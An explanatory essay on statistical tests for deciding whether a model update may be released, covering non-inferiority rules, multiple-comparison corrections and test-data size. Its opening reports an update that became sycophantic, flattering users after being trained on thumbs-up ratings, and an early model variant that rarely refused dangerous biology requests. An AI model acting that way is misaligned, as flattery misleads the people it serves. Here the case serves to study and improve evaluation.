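OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company's tests of a model update missed. The offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets before release, "generally looked good", and the small number of users who got the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional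 reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

More users in the A/B test might not have helped. One of its measures was how often users gave a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and OpenAI had added those same ratings as a training signal in the update. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so sycophancy could improve a model's test results while making the model worse.

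Sycophancy can appear in an answer about medicine, work or a relationship, so dividing the questions by topic would not have been enough to detect it. A grader that checks only facts may also give a flattering answer full marks. To test for sycophancy, a team needs prompts that invite flattery or agreement and a score that falls when the answer is sycophantic. The testers could have started from their vague unease by collecting the conversations that felt wrong, working out what those had in common and writing new prompts to test for it. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

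SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where a suitable test existed. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, had a benchmark for one narrow kind of dangerous request. With the separate safety filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and before the public release OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

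## Is the absence of a significant loss enough to release an update?

A team that tests every class may find no significant loss only because its test set is too small. If the team blocks an update only when some class is significantly worse, a class with ten test queries can never block one, because even getting all ten wrong is not significant after a Bonferroni correction. Removing test data would make the rule even easier to pass.

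### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for deciding whether a slice's performance is still acceptable. In the formulas below, *D* is the measured change in the slice's score (negative for a loss) and σ is the standard error of that change. The tolerance, ε, is the largest loss the team will accept. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z* is 1.645.

| Rule | Release if |
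|---|---|
| Point estimate | *D* ≥ −ε |
| No detected harm | *D* + *z*σ ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority | *D* − *z*σ ≥ −ε |

The point-estimate rule uses the measured change without adjusting for uncertainty. The no-detected-harm rule blocks an update only if even an optimistic estimate of the loss exceeds the tolerance. The non-inferiority rule requires a pessimistic estimate of the loss to be within the tolerance.

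Suppose an update lowers a slice's true score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the update passes if the measured loss is no more than 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21. The true loss is slightly below this limit, so the update passes with probability 0.56, even though the loss is four times the tolerance. Under the non-inferiority rule, the update passes only if the slice has a measured gain of at least 0.11, which happens with probability 0.0008.

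A class with 26 test queries would have a standard error of about 0.10 if the update broke 25% of its answers and fixed 5%. The next table shows how the probability of release changes with the number of queries. It uses the normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest class.

| Test queries | Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% |
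| 26 | 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 6 or 7 | 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

As the data get scarcer, the probability of releasing this harmful update rises towards 95% under the no-detected-harm rule but never exceeds 5% under the non-inferiority rule.

Correcting for many classes makes the no-detected-harm rule even more lenient. With 61 classes, a Bonferroni correction raises the critical *z* from 1.645 to about 3.15. At a standard error of 0.10, the damaged class then passes 95% of the time instead of 56%. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real losses, which allows harmful updates to be released.

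Lialin and colleagues' count of degraded classes is a no-detected-harm test with a tolerance of zero and *z* = 2. If their standard deviation were an accurate standard error of 0.10, the test would miss a class with a true loss of 0.20 half the time. So some classes may have degraded under EWC on the organiser split, even though the count was zero.

Developers of language models also describe updates by whether they detected a significant loss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card (2026) calls the model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor on most categories of disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* system card (2026) reports a score of 0.781 for graphic violence, down from 0.852 for GPT-5.2 Instant, and describes the regression as having low statistical significance. If a fall of seven points is not significant, the data are compatible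 with no change, but they are about equally compatible with a fall of 14 points.

### Non-inferiority testing

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptably worse, rather than the ordinary assumption that it made no difference. The team releases the update only if the data are strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that non-inferiority tests suit a new model with advantages that the score does not capture, such as lower cost. A data patch is similar because it improves one class, and the team needs to know that the other classes have not become too much worse.

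Class C in the earlier example lost 10 points, with a paired standard error of 3.1 points. If we allow 1.645 standard errors on either side, the loss could be from 4.9 to 15.1 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the update clearly fails the non-inferiority rule but just passes the no-detected-harm rule, even though the measured loss is twice the tolerance.

### Why the number of slices needs no correction

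Suppose an update damages the destination slot by more than its tolerance. The team can release the update only if it passes the test for every class, and the destination test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. The tests for the other 60 classes can only block the release. The probability of releasing the update is therefore at most 5%, regardless of the number of classes or how their scores are correlated.

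In an intersection–union test, the team computes a p-value for each class for the hypothesis that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance. It releases the update only if the largest p-value is 0.05 or less. This differs from a search for degraded classes, where each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides whether to release a change. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test. If the aim is to increase music listening, podcast listening might be a guardrail. No metric may be significantly worse, and the experiment must pass validity checks. Guardrail tests need no correction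 for false positives, and *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) calls such correction widespread but unnecessary.

Adding guardrails reduces overall power. If a change is harmless and each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable failure rate of 20% by the number of guardrails, so each of the ten needs a 98% chance of passing.

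Zhang and colleagues simulated both kinds of error. In the harmful case, one slice lost 0.022 on average, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and every other slice gained 0.08. Each slice had 512 test inputs, and on each input the score rose or fell by 0.2. The table shows how many of 20,000 trials the harmful update passed.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
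| No detected harm, with Bonferroni | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority, uncorrected | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7% comes from a hard case for the no-detected-harm rule, because the loss is barely over the tolerance. Releasing this update would therefore do little more damage than the team had agreed to accept. The rule would catch larger losses more often. But with 32 slices, an update with a loss of 0.05, which is two and a half times the tolerance, would still pass about a third of the time.

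In the safe case, every slice gained 0.01. The update passed the non-inferiority rule 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Adding an unnecessary Bonferroni correction reduced the pass rate with 32 slices from 24% to zero. With four times as many test inputs, the uncorrected rule passed the safe update in practically every trial, even with 32 slices.

The 5% limit applies to the chance of releasing any given harmful update, not to the share of released updates that are harmful. If 90 of a team's next 100 updates were like the harmful one in the simulation and ten were like the safe one, then with 32 slices of 512 inputs each, the team would release about two harmful updates and two safe ones. About half of its releases would be harmful.

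### Trying many candidates on the same test data

A team needs to correct for the number of candidate models it tests. It might train a dozen versions with different amounts of old data and release whichever one passes, which gives each harmful version its own chance of passing by luck.

In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were harmful, with a true loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. Each was tested on 2,048 inputs. When any candidate that passed an uncorrected 5% test could be released, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Each candidate needs only about a 3.6% chance of passing to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.975. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. The simulated results were independent, but versions of one parser tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation would usually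 be smaller in practice.

The team can also avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing only that one, or by testing candidates in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure. If the team adjusts a failed candidate and tests it again on the same data, the candidate gets another chance to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a failure as the end of the attempt and require new data for the next one, unless the team had planned for repeated testing.

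*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often updates chosen by overall score fail to improve the model. The simplest rule accepted the best candidate whenever it beat the current model's validation score. Across five collections of classification tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the current model on data set aside from the start. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

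The proposed remedy splits the data into three parts, selects a candidate using two and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. An update passes only if the lower bootstrap bound on its gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. The tasks didn't involve slices, but selecting a candidate that scored best by luck would produce false improvements on slices too.

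### How much test data the rule needs

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real networks, using a public set of 1,797 handwritten digits with each digit as a slice. They trained a small network on all ten digits, then continued training it on only the digits 0 to 4. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and new weights in different proportions, chose the best blend on development data and tested it once. The blends were about as accurate as the old network, but they failed the test in all five runs, so the procedure kept the old network each time.

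They then continued training on all ten digits instead. This raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, which is closer to a useful product update. The chosen blends also averaged higher than the old network, at about 95.5%, but all five runs again kept the old one.

The reason was a lack of power. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, and the tolerance was 3 points. The test used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the scores except their range. For differences between −1 and 1, its margin of error is

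√(2 × ln(1/0.05) / *n*)

With 36 images per digit, the margin is 41 points. To pass, accuracy on a digit would have had to improve by 38 points, which is impossible when the old network already gets more than 90% right. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

A less cautious test needs much less data, but no test can do well with 36 images. If an update broke 5% of the requests in a class, 59 test queries would include none of the broken ones only 4.9% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). So even if the old and updated models agree on every test query, the team needs at least 59 queries to rule out a loss of 5 points, and 99 to rule out a loss of 3. The school intent in TOP has about 50 test queries, so it would fail a test with a 5-point tolerance even if the update changed none of its answers.

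Most updates change some answers, which raises the number of test queries needed. If an update breaks 5% of a class's answers and fixes another 5%, the class needs about 250 queries for an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 5 points. For an 80% chance that all 61 classes pass, each needs about 760 queries. The total is roughly 46,000, or fewer if one query can count for several classes, compared with 9,042 in TOP's whole test set.

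Only requests on which the two models disagree affect the comparison, so the others don't need labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) runs both models on live requests and labels only a sample of those where the outputs differ. If the outputs differ on less than 1% of requests, the loss in exact match must be below 1 point, and the team needs no labels. For harmless updates whose outputs differed more often, the method needed a median of 327 labels to rule out a 1-point loss, compared with 2,906 when labelling every request until the result was clear.

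The method also works for separate slices, such as languages or regions, that the team can identify without labels. A rare class is harder because the team may not know which unlabelled requests belong to it and must still wait for enough of them to arrive. Balachandran's guarantees also don't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to score.

### The case against strict rules

Keeping the old model can also do harm, which strict rules arguably don't account for. In the earlier example, the update fixed 150 requests in class B but got 20 fewer right in class C. Rejecting it avoids the loss in class C but leaves many more failures in class B. Most users would probably want the update if B is a request for directions and C is a request for jokes, but probably not if C is a call to the emergency services.

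OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant despite acknowledging regressions on self-harm and on sexual content, where the score fell from 0.926 to 0.866. A strict rule against regressions would have stopped the release. Whether it should have been stopped depends on how harmful the additional failures were and how much the model improved elsewhere. These are value judgements that a significance test can't settle.

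A tolerance of zero can also block almost all improvement. Under the non-inferiority rule, a class that the update didn't affect on average would pass only about 5% of the time, because the data would have to show that the class had improved. A patch aimed at one class would have almost no chance of passing 61 such tests.

The usual approach is to set a tolerance for each class before seeing any results, based on how much a loss would harm users. If a class receives 1,000 requests a day, a tolerance of 2 percentage points allows 20 more failures a day, and the team can decide whether that is acceptable. Setting the tolerance afterwards makes it tempting to choose one that the update happens to pass. Zhang and colleagues also warn against basing the tolerance on measurement uncertainty, since the classes with the fewest test examples would then get the loosest tolerances.

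The team can reserve the strict test for the classes that matter most. With five critical classes instead of 61, it needs about 460 queries per class, or 2,300 in total, to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing, under the same assumptions as before. For the remaining classes, the team can block the update only if it detects a loss, and accept that it will miss some. Spotify's rule combines the two kinds of test similarly. Combining them seems more realistic for a parser than requiring proof for every rare slot, but it leaves the remaining classes largely unprotected.

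If every class is allowed to lose 2 points, the overall score can fall too, so the team should also require evidence of an improvement in the total or in the target class. Losses within the tolerance also add up, so ten updates that each lower a class's score by 2 points would leave it 20 points lower. This gradual decline is known as "bio-creep" in research on approving changes to medical devices. Balachandran limits the probability of ever certifying a loss above the tolerance across a whole series of updates, but smaller losses can still accumulate. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every update with a fixed earlier model, or setting a total tolerance for the series.

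### What to do with an update that fails

An update can fail the release check because it does too much damage or because there is too little test data to tell whether it does. If the measured change is near zero but very uncertain, the team should collect more test queries before changing the model. If the measured loss is well beyond the tolerance, more test data probably won't help, and the team can keep the old model while it works on a better update.

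Mixing more old data into the training is the obvious first repair, but it doesn't prevent every new error. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, gave the new model all the old data as well as the new. When they retrained from the original pretrained model, about 3% of test inputs still went from right to wrong. Starting from the old model instead reduced this somewhat, and interpolating between the two sets of weights reduced it further:

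θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

At α = 0 this is the updated model, and at α = 1 it is the old one. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of all test inputs that went from right to wrong, averaged over ten training seeds.

| Dataset | Old model | Retrained on all data | Fine-tuned from old model | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE (voice-assistant requests) | 81.8% | 83.4% / 3.3% | 83.2% / 2.8% | 83.4% / 1.4% |
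| Banking77 (banking requests) | 82.8% | 86.2% / 3.0% | 86.3% / 1.6% | 85.5% / 0.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 85.0% | 88.0% / 3.4% | 88.3% / 2.4% | 88.0% / 1.5% |

Interpolation lets the team try different values of α without retraining, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run. It works only if the updated model started from the old one, so that their weights are still close. Intermediate blends of the old model and one retrained from the original pretrained weights have low accuracy.

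Interpolation worked less well when the update added classes that the old model had not been trained on. On AG News, it gave no improvement over retraining. On MASSIVE, it reduced negative flips from 3.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.2%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* handles such updates by changing the training to protect the old classes, which reduced negative flips on CIFAR-100 from 14.0% to 9.3%.

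Schumann and colleagues counted flips over the whole test set, so their results don't show whether interpolation protects rare classes. Interpolation may also undo part of the gain in the target class, especially if the old model barely recognised that class. In the experiment where training continued on only half the digits, the single-proportion blends that Zhang and colleagues chose moved only 2.5% to 12% of the way from the old weights to the new ones. These blends recovered the old accuracy mainly by staying close to the old network. Harmon and colleagues also found that averaging weights didn't reliably reduce forgetting in language models. Each value of α is another candidate, so the team should choose one on development data and then test it once.

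The team can also run both models and send only the riskiest requests to the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried this with 10% of requests, chosen by signals such as low confidence. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, low confidence caught 40% of the negative flips on school mathematics problems, compared with about 10% for a random choice. But the old model also fails on some requests that the update had fixed. Of three cases the paper describes, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems, and the signal was chosen after the results were known.

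If the damage to a parser is confined to one class, routing requests between the old and updated versions may be simpler. The team could use the old parser's output whenever it assigns a request to class C, and the updated parser's output for everything else. Running both takes more compute, and the old parser will sometimes wrongly assign requests from other classes to C. The combination is also a new candidate, so the team has to test it on fresh data before releasing it.
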